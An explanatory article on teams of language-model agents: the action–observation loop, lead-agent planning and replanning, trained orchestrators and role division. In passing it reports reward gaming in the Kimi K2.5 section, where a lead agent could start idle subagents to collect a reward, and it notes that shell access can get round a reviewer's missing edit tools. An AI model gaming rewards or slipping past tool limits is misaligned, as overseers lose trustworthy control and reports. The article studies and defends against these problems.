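# Teams of language-model agents: how they plan, browse the web and run code, and why long tasks fail

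## What an agent is, and what makes several of them a team

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a web search or a shell command. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then outputs its next request. A team is several agents that work on one task and pass results to each other. Companies and researchers use single agents and teams to write software, gather information from the web and prove theorems. Most teams have a few members, though one in 2026 had a thousand.

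A language model is a program that continues a given text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words, and providers bill by the token. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and this limit is called its context window. The window has to hold the instructions, the task, whatever the model has looked up so far, and the text it is writing. A programming tutorial by Noqta lists a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 200,000 for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.

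On its own, a language model only produces text. It cannot open a web page or retain anything between calls. The software around the model, called the harness, opens pages for it and adds whatever it needs from earlier calls to each new input.

### One turn of the loop

At the start of each turn, the harness sends the model a history containing the task, a description of the available tools, and every earlier action with its result. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The harness runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the history, and calls the model again. One reply can contain several tool calls. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system that turns mathematical literature into proofs a computer can check, each reply comes with a list of tool calls. The software runs the permitted ones and starts another turn unless the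 list is empty.

Harnesses differ in how they end a run. In the simplest ones, the run ends when the model replies without a tool call. *FormaTheoria* lets an agent finish only after a separate review has accepted its output. Many harnesses also set a maximum number of turns, in case the agent never meets the condition for finishing.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations. For a single agent at turn t they come to this:

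- aₜ = π(hₜ)
- oₜ = E(aₜ)
- hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history, and π is the policy, the rule that maps a history to an action. In practice, the policy is the language model. The action aₜ is a tool call, E is the environment the tool acts on, and oₜ is the observation that comes back. The sign ⊕ means "append". The first history, h₀, contains only the task. Once the history outgrows the context window, some of its content has to be dropped. The full record of a run, from first message to last result, is its trajectory.

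Suppose someone asks an agent what year the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize, and the agent has three tools: search, open and answer.

| t | History hₜ | Action aₜ | Observation oₜ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The question | search("Sydney Opera House architect") | A list of links; the first names Jørn Utzon |
| 1 | The question, the search and its results | open(the encyclopedia page on Utzon) | The text of the page, including a line on the Pritzker Prize of 2003 |
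| 2 | All of the above, with the whole page | answer("2003") | None; the harness passes the answer on and stops |

The second action depends on the first observation because the question doesn't contain the name Utzon. A model may well have learned the name already, but it would still depend on the observation for facts it hasn't learned. The history also grows with every turn, so at t = 2 the model processes the entire page again to use one line. If every turn adds m tokens, the model processes about mn²/2 tokens of history over n turns, though caching reduces the computation this takes.

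Kim and colleagues use this dependence on feedback to define agentic tasks. A task counts as agentic if the best policy that can interact with the environment outscores the best possible single-pass answer by more than a set fraction of the interactive policy's score. The label depends on what current models can do. Fixing a bug in a large program currently takes interaction, but Kim and colleagues expect some such tasks to become solvable in one pass as models improve.

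The table leaves out the text that the model writes for its own use before it chooses a tool call. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave the loop its usual form, includes this text by enlarging the set A of actions that affect the environment to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An action from L is called a "thought". It doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it goes into the history, so later turns can build on it. In a thought, the model might split the question into parts, pull a date out of a long page, or note that a search has failed and needs rewording.

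For their question-answering tests, Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model a few trajectories written by people, plus three actions for using Wikipedia. *Search* returned the first five sentences of an entry, *lookup* returned the next sentence containing a given string, and *finish* submitted the answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, the model scored 27.4% with thoughts and actions together and 25.7% with actions alone. On the fact-checking set Fever, the scores were 60.9% and 58.9%. Thoughts alone did better than the combination on HotpotQA (29.4%) and worse on Fever (56.3%), though all these differences are small.

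*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) goes further, attributing the model's performance on AlfWorld, a text game, to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the problem, and not to the alternation of thought and action or the content of the thoughts. This is a serious objection to the original explanation of why ReAct worked. It is a weaker objection to the loop of action and observation, which has outlasted the original prompts. *AIProver* (2026), another system for turning research mathematics into computer-checked form, still uses ReAct-style harnesses.

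### Workflow or agent

People use the word "agent" for different things, and the programmer Simon Willison complained in a note that most of them assume everyone else shares their definition. To avoid this, he recommends the Anthropic document from which his note takes its title, *Building effective agents* (December 2024). Its distinction between workflows and agents has become a common reference point. In a workflow, a programmer has written the sequence of steps in advance and models only fill them in, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next.

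In a typical workflow, one model call writes an outline, code checks it against some criteria, and a second call writes the document. Another workflow sorts customers' messages into refunds, technical problems and general questions, and sends each kind to its own prompt. A workflow could also answer the Opera House question by searching for the building, extracting the architect's name, opening the page and extracting the year, but the same steps would fail for a building with two architects. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more to run, and their errors can compound.

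The boundary between workflows and agents is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic counts as a workflow a pattern in which a central model splits the task into subtasks at run time and hands them to other models, even though no programmer wrote those subtasks. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, from May 2026, describes a newer feature of the company's coding agent that is even harder to classify, in which the model writes a script that starts tens to hundreds of further agents.

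Anthropic's documentation for the feature attributes the difference to "who holds the plan". If the model coordinates turn by turn, every result goes into its context window, whereas a script handles the loops and branches itself, keeps intermediate results in its own variables, and returns only the final answer to the model. The script can follow only the steps written in it, and the software that runs it blocks access to the clock and the random-number generator so that a restarted run repeats the same calls. The arrangement seems best described as layered, with an agent writing a workflow whose steps are themselves agents.

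### When several loops are a team

Two or more agents are a team if they exchange messages or share a store, such as a directory of files or a database. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, each agent i has its own policy πᵢ and history hᵢ. The system also has a communication structure, which determines which agents can send messages to which others, and rules for combining outputs and deciding when to stop.

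The separate histories matter most. An agent knows about another's work only through messages or files, and as Kim and colleagues point out, compressing one agent's context into a message loses information. Copies of a single model are a team if each has its own history.

For the same reason, a model that reflects on its own work is not a team, however many rounds of criticism it goes through. Each criticism is added to the same history, and the next call includes the draft, the objections and everything that led up to them, so nothing has to pass from one agent to another. Kim and colleagues explicitly exclude self-reflection because all the decisions still happen in one place. If the harness starts a second loop with its own tools and shows it only the finished draft, that loop is a second agent, even if the same model drives both. The second agent doesn't have the first agent's reasons,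 which can make its review worse, but it also isn't shown the first agent's failed attempts.

Agents that attempt the same task separately, with a program collecting the results afterward, are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues count them as a multi-agent system. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) uses them as a baseline for comparison with teams. The teams in that paper have no roles or leader, only a shared directory through which one agent's discovery can reach another while both are still working. By the definition above, agents making separate attempts become a team only once discoveries can pass between them during the work.

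Teams at the other end have a clear hierarchy, in which a lead agent plans, hands out subtasks and combines the results, and workers carry out the subtasks. This needs hardly any new machinery, because delegation can be a tool call. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system where parent and child agents run the same loop, and one of the tools in that loop starts a child. For the parent, aₜ is the instruction to the child and oₜ is the child's report. The child may take fifty turns of its own, none of which need to enter the parent's history. The hardest proofs used more than 300 children in one run.

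A subagent is a worker that ends after a single subtask, while a teammate stays for many. Claude Code offers both. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagents report only to the conversation that started them, while teammates write to each other directly and can share a task list. The teammate arrangement is less mature. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, but have trouble with long-lived peers when there is no clear hierarchy.

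### From one loop to a thousand

ReAct supplied the loop for a single agent in 2022. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 split a user's goal into subtasks and work through them with a web browser and files, without waiting for a new command at each step. Two systems for teams of agents followed that August. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lets developers program conversations in which every participant can send and receive messages, with rules for who answers whom. Its "agents" can also be people, or plain tools that execute code. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gave agents the job titles of a software company, from product manager to quality-assurance engineer, and a fixed order of work. Its agents share structured documents instead of chatting as earlier teams did, and they post these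 documents to a common pool from which each role takes what it needs.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a lead agent that draws up a plan, picks the next worker and revises the plan when work stalls. The lead calls on one worker at a time. One of the team's five members, the terminal, contains no language model. In Anthropic's 2025 research feature, the lead agent started several search subagents in parallel (The Decoder, *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*). Each subagent had its own context window. Willison quotes Anthropic's reasoning that the subagents explore different sides of a question at once and condense what they find for the lead.

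Coding teams then put many agents to work on the same files. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents writing one program in a shared codebase without active human intervention. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) reported the same day in February that Claude Code now let ordinary users set up a lead agent with parallel teammates. By November, a team had reached 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, in an experiment on Fermat's Last Theorem described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated machine where its code could run without reaching other systems, and the team coordinated through a general-purpose database and a shared code repository.

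## How the lead agent makes a plan and revises it

A lead agent has to divide a task before it knows what its workers will find, so parts of its first plan are often wrong. Harnesses differ in how much of the plan they fix at the start, what makes the lead agent change it, and whether the user can influence it. Magentic-One, a team of agents Microsoft released in 2024, is a useful first example because it keeps the plan and the record of progress in separate documents and has exact rules for replacing the plan.

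### Magentic-One's two loops

Fourney and colleagues call these documents ledgers. In the outer loop, the lead agent writes a task ledger, which starts with four lists: facts that the user supplied or the team has verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. The guesses are things the model seems to have learned in training but hasn't checked. Workers can fall back on them if they get stuck or run out of time. The lead agent then reads a short description of each worker and adds a plan that lists the steps in plain language and names a worker for each.

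The plan serves as a hint, and neither the lead agent nor the workers have to follow it exactly. The inner loop determines what actually happens. On every pass through it, the lead agent answers five questions, and the answers form the progress ledger:

- Is the task done?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which worker should act next?
- What instruction or question should that worker get?

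If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a stall counter goes up by one. The team carries on while the count is two or less, which gives it some room to recover from small errors. Above two, the lead agent goes back to the outer loop and writes a new plan. In outline:

```
write the task ledger: facts, things to look up, things to derive, guesses
add a plan
repeat                                        (outer loop)
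    clear the workers' histories; stalls = 0
    repeat                                    (inner loop)
        answer the five questions
        if the task is done: give the final answer and stop
        if the team is looping or not progressing: stalls = stalls + 1
        if stalls > 2: leave the inner loop
        send the instruction to the chosen worker and read its reply
    work out what went wrong and what the team has learned
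    update the task ledger and rewrite the plan
if time or attempts run out at any point: give the best guess and stop
```

Clearing the histories removes failed attempts that might draw the workers back to the old approach. It also removes anything useful a worker found, unless the lead agent has copied it into the ledger.

Fourney and colleagues tested the system in 2024 on three sets of tasks. GAIA has questions that take several steps and tools to answer, such as which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. WebArena has 812 tasks on imitation websites, and AssistantBench has questions that would take a person several minutes of browsing. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the only model, the system solved 32.3% of GAIA's test questions and 32.8% of the WebArena tasks. Using o1-preview for the outer loop and for writing code raised the GAIA score to 38.0%, compared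 with 92% for people. This version scored 27.7% on AssistantBench. Other systems soon scored higher, and *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lists one that had reached 80% on GAIA by July 2025.

In 2024, Fourney and colleagues replaced the lead agent with a simpler one that kept no ledgers and only chose who acted next, and the team's performance on GAIA fell by 31%. Removing the worker that reads files lowered it by 39%. These must be relative drops, because the full team solved only about a third of the questions. The ledgers therefore seem to matter about as much as a worker does, but the simpler lead agent also had no loop detection and gave the workers no explicit instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the ledgers.

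Fourney and colleagues suspect that this planning adds a fixed overhead that is worthwhile mainly on long tasks. Their evidence is mixed. On AssistantBench, their team of agents did worse than the best competing system on easy questions and slightly better on hard ones. On GAIA, it did slightly better at the easiest level (54.8% against 53.8%) and worse at the hardest (22.9% against 26.5%).

The stall counter didn't prevent stalling. When Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o label the faults in the agents' logs, the most common label was for repeating failed actions, such as rerunning an unsuccessful search. The counter goes up only if the lead agent recognizes the repetition, and a model that can't think of a better search may also be bad at noticing that it needs one.

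### A constructed example: the electricity use of ten companies

Here is a constructed example, with invented companies and figures. A user asks for the electricity use that ten companies, A to J, reported for 2024 and 2025, the growth of each, and a chart. The team has Magentic-One's four workers: one for the web, one for files, a coder, and a terminal that runs the coder's programs. The task ledger might look like this before and after one revision:

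| Part of the ledger | First version | After the stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given or verified facts | The ten names and the two years | The names and years; both figures for every company except G; G's report is a scan that the file worker can't read |
| Facts to look up | 20 electricity figures | G's two figures |
| Facts to derive | Growth of each company: 2025 figure ÷ 2024 figure − 1 | The same |
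| Guesses | Each company's latest annual report covers both years | G may also have put its figures on a web page |
| Plan | 1. Web worker: download the ten reports. 2. File worker: extract two figures from each. 3. Coder: write a program for the growth and the chart. 4. Terminal: run it. | 1. Web worker: search G's website for the figures; if they aren't there, open the scan in the browser and read the screenshots. 2. Coder: write the program. 3. Terminal: run it. |

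The first plan works for nine companies. Then the inner loop reaches G:

| Pass | Lead agent's assessment | Stalls | Instruction | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | Progressing | 0 | File worker: find the electricity figures in G's report | No text on any page |
| 22 | No progress | 1 | File worker: look for "energy" on pages 30 to 40 | No text on these pages |
| 23 | Repeating itself | 2 | Web worker: download the report again | The same file |
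| 24 | Repeating itself | 3 | None; back to the outer loop | |

Pass 22 was a reasonable attempt, and a counter that allowed no stalls would have prevented it. By pass 24, the lead agent has learned that the document's format is the problem, so the new plan gives the job to the web worker, which can read images. The lead agent also moves 18 figures from the second list to the first. Otherwise, the workers would have to collect them again, because the harness clears their histories before the new plan starts.

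The web worker finds a page that lists 410 gigawatt-hours for 2024 and 492 for 2025. The coder's program computes G's growth as 492/410 − 1, or 20%, and draws the chart. On the next pass, the lead agent answers yes to the first question.

### Fixed plans, single steps and plans edited with the user

Magentic-One's approach lies between two simpler ones. In the first, the lead agent writes the whole plan in advance and the team carries it out. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such plans as graphs in which each node is a subtask and each arrow carries a result from one subtask to another. The graph makes it easy to see which subtasks can run at the same time. The ten downloads can, because they don't depend on each other, but the chart has to wait for all the figures. A fixed plan also requires little communication during the work. But the team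 can deal with G's unreadable report only if the lead agent foresaw that problem and included a branch for it.

The other simple approach is to have no plan and choose one step at a time, as in the basic loop of action and observation. Such an agent would respond to the unreadable report immediately, since it has no plan to abandon. But a step that looks good now can cause trouble later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, which is good enough for short tasks but fails on long ones. In the electricity example, an agent might take each company's figure from the first source it finds, and discover only when drawing the chart that some figures cover a single country and others the whole world.

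In practice the distinction is less sharp, because many harnesses put a plan in the model's instructions but don't enforce it. The model still chooses one step at a time and may drift from the plan.

A third approach is to edit the plan with the user. Magentic-UI, which Microsoft adapted from Magentic-One, starts in a planning mode. If the request is unclear, the lead agent asks a question. Otherwise it drafts a list of steps, each with a title, details and a worker's name. The user can rewrite the steps or ask for changes, and work starts only after the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as Python programs, which would allow more complicated plans, but chose plain language because users can read it.

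In their example of why this helps, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might sensibly plan to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. The request is clear, but the user's knowledge would improve the plan. Finding this out beforehand also takes much less effort than correcting the agent after it has worked for an hour.

Once work begins, the lead agent tracks the current step. On each pass it decides whether the step is complete and whether the plan needs changing, without waiting for a fixed number of stalls. If the plan needs changing, the system returns to planning mode and asks the user to approve the new version. The user also counts as a member of the team, so the lead agent can give them a step such as proving to a website that a person is present, though it is instructed to try the other workers first.

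Mozannar and colleagues measured the benefit of a user's help by having a language model play the user on 162 GAIA questions. The system solved 30.3% of them with GPT-4o and no user. It solved 42.6% when a stronger model, o4-mini, played the user, and 51.9% when GPT-4o played the user and had access to a person's written solution plan for each question.

The last gain, of 21.6 percentage points, is hard to attribute to better planning. The simulated user could help with the plan, but it could also answer questions during the work and supply the final answer if the agents had none. It supplied the answer in 18% of the questions, which is close to the whole gain, although some of those answers will have been wrong. Mozannar and colleagues also tuned the simulated user's prompt to stop it from giving away answers contained in the solution plans, but it still did so in 6% of the questions that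 the agents answered themselves. An experiment in which the user could only edit the plan would be more informative.

Twelve real users each tried the system for an hour. They often edited the plan before accepting it, mostly to add their preferences, and several found this easy. Changing the plan during the work was less reliable, and one participant complained that the system seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Five of the twelve said they would like to use the system frequently.

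He and colleagues address a related problem in their prototype, in which users edit the plan as a graph. If a user asks for a change and the model rewrites the whole plan, it may alter parts that were fine. Users can instead select some of the subtasks, and the system sends the model only these, along with the inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest of the plan, which stays unchanged. In the electricity example, the user could change how the team handles company G without the model altering the plan for the other nine.

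### Lead agents trained for the job

The lead agents described so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. In 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to lead. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The difficult part is deciding what to score. A correct final answer doesn't show that the lead agent divided the work well, since one worker may have done all the useful work.

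In *AgentConductor*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to act as the lead agent and design teams of agents for programming contests. The model has three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest models have a trillion or more. For each problem, the lead agent estimates the difficulty and writes a graph of agents, specifying each one's role and whose output it reads. The team then writes a program, and the harness tests it. If the program fails, the lead agent sees the errors and designs a second team.

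The reward has three parts. The first deducts up to 2 points for a missing or malformed graph. The second gives 1.5 points to a program that passes the tests, 1 point to a program that runs but gives wrong answers, and less to a program that doesn't compile. The third is higher for graphs with few agents and connections, and includes a penalty for using more than four agents on easy problems, seven on medium ones or ten on hard ones.

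On APPS, a large set of programming problems, AgentConductor solved 58.8%, and the best competing team, the simulated software company MetaGPT, solved 51.3%. The difference is 7.5 percentage points, a relative improvement of 14.6%, though Wang and colleagues describe it as 14.6 percentage points. On two other sets of contest problems, AgentConductor led the best competitor by less than two points. Reinforcement learning clearly helped the lead agent, however. When it had learned only from example graphs written by GPT-4o, it reached 29.8% on APPS. Dropping the reward for small teams lowered the APPS score to 52.6%, so smaller teams were more accurate on these problems as well as cheaper to run.

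In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (April 2026), Yuan, Xiong and colleagues describe ParaManager, a four-billion-parameter lead agent that directs three larger models. Its workers and tools share a common format, so it calls a critic or a programmer the same way it calls a search engine. Every call returns a result and a status, such as "OK" or "timeout". The lead agent can make up to four calls at once in each of twelve rounds.

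Its reward is a sum of four terms:

- 1 for a correct final answer
- up to 1 for well-formed calls
- up to 1 for variety, half of it for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round and half for using at least three different tools
- up to 1 for economy, which shrinks once the run exceeds 12,288 tokens or a set tool budget, and reaches zero at twice those amounts

Before this stage, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on 4,470 successful runs, favoring those that had recovered from a failed tool call. Without this training, the model's early attempts rarely contained valid tool calls, and it learned to avoid tools and answer directly.

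ParaManager averaged 70.5% over eight sets of mathematics, science and programming questions. The best single model averaged 66.9% with a majority vote over eight answers. ParaManager's score fell to 66.5% when it could make only one call at a time, and to 65.5% when all its workers used the same model. Both differences suggest that it gains from comparing independent answers. On the mathematics problems, parallel calls used more tokens than sequential ones (about 55,000 against 47,000) but took less time (529 seconds against 660). Yuan and colleagues don't give token counts for majority voting, so it isn't clear how much of ParaManager's advantage over voting would remain if both used the same number of tokens. On the two programming sets, ParaManager did no better than the best single models.

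The largest system of this kind is the agent swarm in Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Kimi's announcement, it can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on one task. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that only the lead agent learns during this training. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the lead agent treats their reports like any other tool result. This avoids having to work out whether the lead agent or a subagent deserves the credit for a good answer. The reward is:

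r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The first, r_parallel, rewards starting subagents. Moonshot added it because lead agents tended to fall back on doing all the work alone, much as ParaManager did without its preparation. But a model can earn this reward by starting subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. During training, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero, leaving only r_perf.

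Moonshot also limits each run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the run takes when subagents work side by side:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

In each stage t, the formula adds the lead agent's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the lead agent in the electricity example takes one step to start ten subagents, one per company. Nine of them need 8 steps each, and the one working on G needs 30. The subagents take 102 steps in total, but the stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. Finding a quicker way to get G's figures would reduce this number, but splitting the work on the other nine companies further wouldn't.

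On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. Moonshot emphasizes this comparison, but the report also has a fairer one, with a single agent that discards its accumulated history when the context window fills up. That agent scored 74.9%, so most of the gain came from dealing with the limited window, and the swarm added another 3.5 points. On WideSearch, where the task is to fill in large tables from the web, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. None of these comparisons measures how well K2.5 would have led a swarm without the special training.

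*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained lead agent, but notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to reproduce the training. Others can still test the model. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten models each lead the same pool of workers on eight kinds of task. They barred the lead agents from using tools or answering by themselves, so the scores depend mainly on how well each model divides the work and combines the results.

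K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but other models saved more time with fewer. Its average score was 32.8%, compared with 50.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the ten. However, it came second on two tasks that depend on choosing suitable workers. The test is somewhat unfavorable to K2.5 because it learned to lead copies of itself but here had to lead smaller models from other companies. Still, Moonshot's training seems to have been more reliable at teaching K2.5 to use many subagents than at teaching it to benefit from them. The models were generally worse at combining the workers' results than at dividing the task or assigning the parts.

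### Where plans go wrong

Replanning helps only if the lead agent finds out that the plan is failing. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans that a program can execute, distinguishes immediate failures from latent ones. Trying to chop vegetables before picking up a knife is an immediate failure. The step can't run, so the agent can replan. A latent failure breaks no rule when the step runs, so the agent gets no feedback until later, when the damage may be impossible to repair.

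G's unreadable report caused an immediate failure, which the stall counter detected. The lead agent also guessed in its first plan that each company's latest report would cover both years. Suppose C's report does, but C began counting its leased buildings in 2025 and never adjusted its 2024 figure. The file worker extracts both numbers, the program runs, and the chart greatly overstates C's growth. The stall counter stays at zero because every pass looks like progress.

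Magentic-UI's replanning rates fit this account. In WebGames, a set of browser puzzles that display a password when solved, the system changed its plan in 52.9% of tasks, about as often as it failed. The missing password made failure obvious. Most tasks have no such signal, so the agent has to judge whether it has finished.

A wrong assumption can also do damage when the failure is visible. *Prune4Web* (2025) describes a web agent whose planner overlooked the "View All" and "Most Popular" links on a page and kept sending the agent through one category filter after another. The agent never got out of this loop, even though the part of the system that found and clicked page elements worked well throughout.

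Plans also fail when they include subtasks that the workers can't do. Magentic-One's web worker couldn't hover over an item or drag it, which made some maps unusable, and its file worker converted every document to text and so couldn't answer questions about figures. The lead agent had only short descriptions of the workers. The team sometimes worked around a missing ability. When Fourney and colleagues removed the agents that write and run code, the file worker read a program and predicted its output. This solved the task, but predicting a program's output is much less dependable than running the program.

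The third common fault is needless work, either too many subtasks or too many components in what the agents are building. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, paraphrases one user who spent a long time reviewing plans because the agent kept proposing unnecessary components, including a new email service when the project already had one. Every extra subtask uses tokens and gives the lead agent another result to combine, and combining results was the step at which the models in SwarmBench were weakest.

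Bad plans don't cause most failures, though. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 1.8% of the reports concerned an unexpected or overcomplicated plan, while 11.5% concerned an agent that departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Users may notice such departures more easily than a mediocre plan, so the true difference could be smaller. But *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), which tested planning and execution separately, supports the same conclusion. Writing plans in a formal planning language made them more concise and better directed at the goal than plans in ordinary language, but the main bottleneck was still executing individual steps on the page.

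## How roles are divided and who talks to whom

A lead agent assigns each subtask to one of the roles on its team. Developers usually divide these roles by tool, by job title or by the information each subtask needs. They also decide which agents can message each other, which matters more as the team grows.

### Tools, job titles and information

Magentic-One divides its four workers by tool, such as the web browser or the terminal. Fourney and colleagues think this makes each decision easier for a model, because the lead agent picks one of four workers instead of one of dozens of actions, and the web worker then picks from a short list that includes clicking and scrolling. They compare the arrangement to telephone technical support, in that the lead agent decides what should be done but can't operate the browser itself. It sends the web worker an instruction and gets back a screenshot and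 a description.

*AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides roles in much the same way, with separate agents for research, browser use, file analysis and report writing. A fifth agent writes new tools when the team lacks one it needs. Each agent has its own small toolset, so the lead agent's choice stays manageable as the number of tools grows.

According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a single agent often struggles to pick the right tool once it has 20 or more. But Anthropic suggests first trying a search function that loads tool descriptions only when the model needs them. This can cut token use by up to 85% and makes tool choice more accurate, so a long list of tools is no longer a strong reason to build a team.

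Teams that divide roles by job title copy the structure of a human company. In MetaGPT, a product manager writes the requirements and an architect turns them into a list of files and interfaces. A project manager then distributes the work, engineers write the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests. *ChatDev* (2023), another simulated software company, goes through design, coding and testing. It handles each subtask as a dialogue between an agent that instructs and an agent that assists. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven job titles in ChatDev, from chief executive to tester. Developers still build teams like this, such as *OrgAgent* (2026), which has chief executive, technology and operating officers alongside a drafter and a reviewer.

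Giving an agent a job title seems to add little by itself. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the role and kept the model, task and datasets the same. All the professional labels gave nearly identical results, and none did better than having no role. The experiment used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, on five datasets, so results might differ with a larger model or a different kind of task.

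Roles change which agent does what. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compared teams working on competition mathematics with and without role descriptions. With roles, all the agents on a team asserted their own final answers in the first cycle at most 12% of the time. Without roles, this happened at least 84.6% of the time, mainly because the planner answered the question instead of planning. Part of this difference comes from the prompts, since the ones without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer. The specialization didn't improve the team's first answer.

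In MetaGPT, the product manager can search the web, the engineer can run code, and each role has to produce a document in a fixed format. If assigning roles helps, these tools and formats are a more likely reason than a job title such as "architect" in the prompt.

Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information each part needs. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already contains the reasons behind the code. A separate tester and reviewer would each need a message explaining those reasons. Anthropic compares this to a game of telephone, in which every handoff loses some detail. In one of its experiments, a team with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic doesn't report how good the finished work was, so the experiment doesn't show how dividing the roles affected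 quality.

Hong and colleagues also worried about the telephone game when they designed MetaGPT. They used fixed document formats meant to reduce the information lost in each handoff, whereas Anthropic's approach is to have fewer handoffs.

In the electricity example from the previous section, the team divided its roles by tool, so only the file worker saw the empty pages in G's report, and only the web worker could look elsewhere. The lead agent took four passes to make the connection. Dividing the work by information instead would give each company its own agent, with both sets of tools. G's agent would see the empty pages and go straight back to the website. The lead agent would need only two figures for each company and a note on what they cover.

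This works because the ten companies are almost unrelated. Anthropic's other examples of good boundaries are market research on Asia and on Europe, and two parts of a program with an agreed interface between them. Dividing the planning, writing and testing of one feature among agents is a bad choice, because each phase depends on details of the previous one. Checking is an exception, because an agent that runs a test suite needs the finished program and the criteria but not the history of how the program was written.

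Some roles that look like job titles also meet Anthropic's standard. Its documentation suggests reviewing a code change with three agents, one each for security, speed and test coverage. All three start from the same finished code, and none needs the others' reasoning. Anthropic also sees a case for separate roles when their instructions would conflict, as with a patient customer-support agent and a strict code reviewer.

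### How a harness sets a role

In most harnesses, a role consists of a system prompt, a list of permitted tools and a description. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every call. In Claude Code, all of this fits in a short text file. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the format, and a constructed role for the electricity task could look like this:

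```
---
name: company-reader
description: Finds the electricity use of one company. Start one per company.
tools: WebSearch, WebFetch, Read
model: sonnet
---
Find the electricity use that this company reported for 2024 and 2025.
Return both figures, their sources, and which sites they cover.
If the report has no readable text, search the rest of the website.
```

The lead agent sees a subagent's description when it decides whether to delegate, and the harness loads the text at the bottom only when the subagent runs. A vague description can therefore leave a good subagent unused. A long one takes up space in the lead agent's context window, and Claude Code shows a warning when the descriptions together exceed 15,000 tokens.

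The tool list limits an agent more firmly than the prompt does. A model may ignore an instruction not to edit files, but it can't call an editing tool that the harness hasn't given it. Leaving out the editing tools doesn't always prevent edits, though. One of Anthropic's examples is a code reviewer that has no tools for writing or editing files but can use the shell, where commands can also change files. For a role that should only read a database, Anthropic adds a script that inspects each command and blocks any that would change the data.

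*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, uses "static role allocation" to mean that developers specify the roles before the task begins. In other systems, roles emerge during the work. For instance, AgentConductor's lead agent wrote a new set of roles for each programming problem.

The lead agent also needs a way to hand over the work. Tang, Fan and Huang (2025), in *AutoAgent*, use a tool call for this. Their lead agent has only three tools:

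- `transfer_to_web_agent`
- `transfer_to_coding_agent`
- `transfer_to_local_file_agent`

The lead agent can't search, read or calculate, so it has to delegate everything. Each worker has its own tools plus `transfer_back_to_orchestrate_agent`, which it calls when it has finished. Workers have no tools for transferring to each other. If the web agent downloads a document, it can't open the file and has to transfer back so that the lead agent can call the file agent. If the file agent can't open it either, the work goes back to the lead agent and then to the coding agent, which makes four transfers before an agent reads the document.

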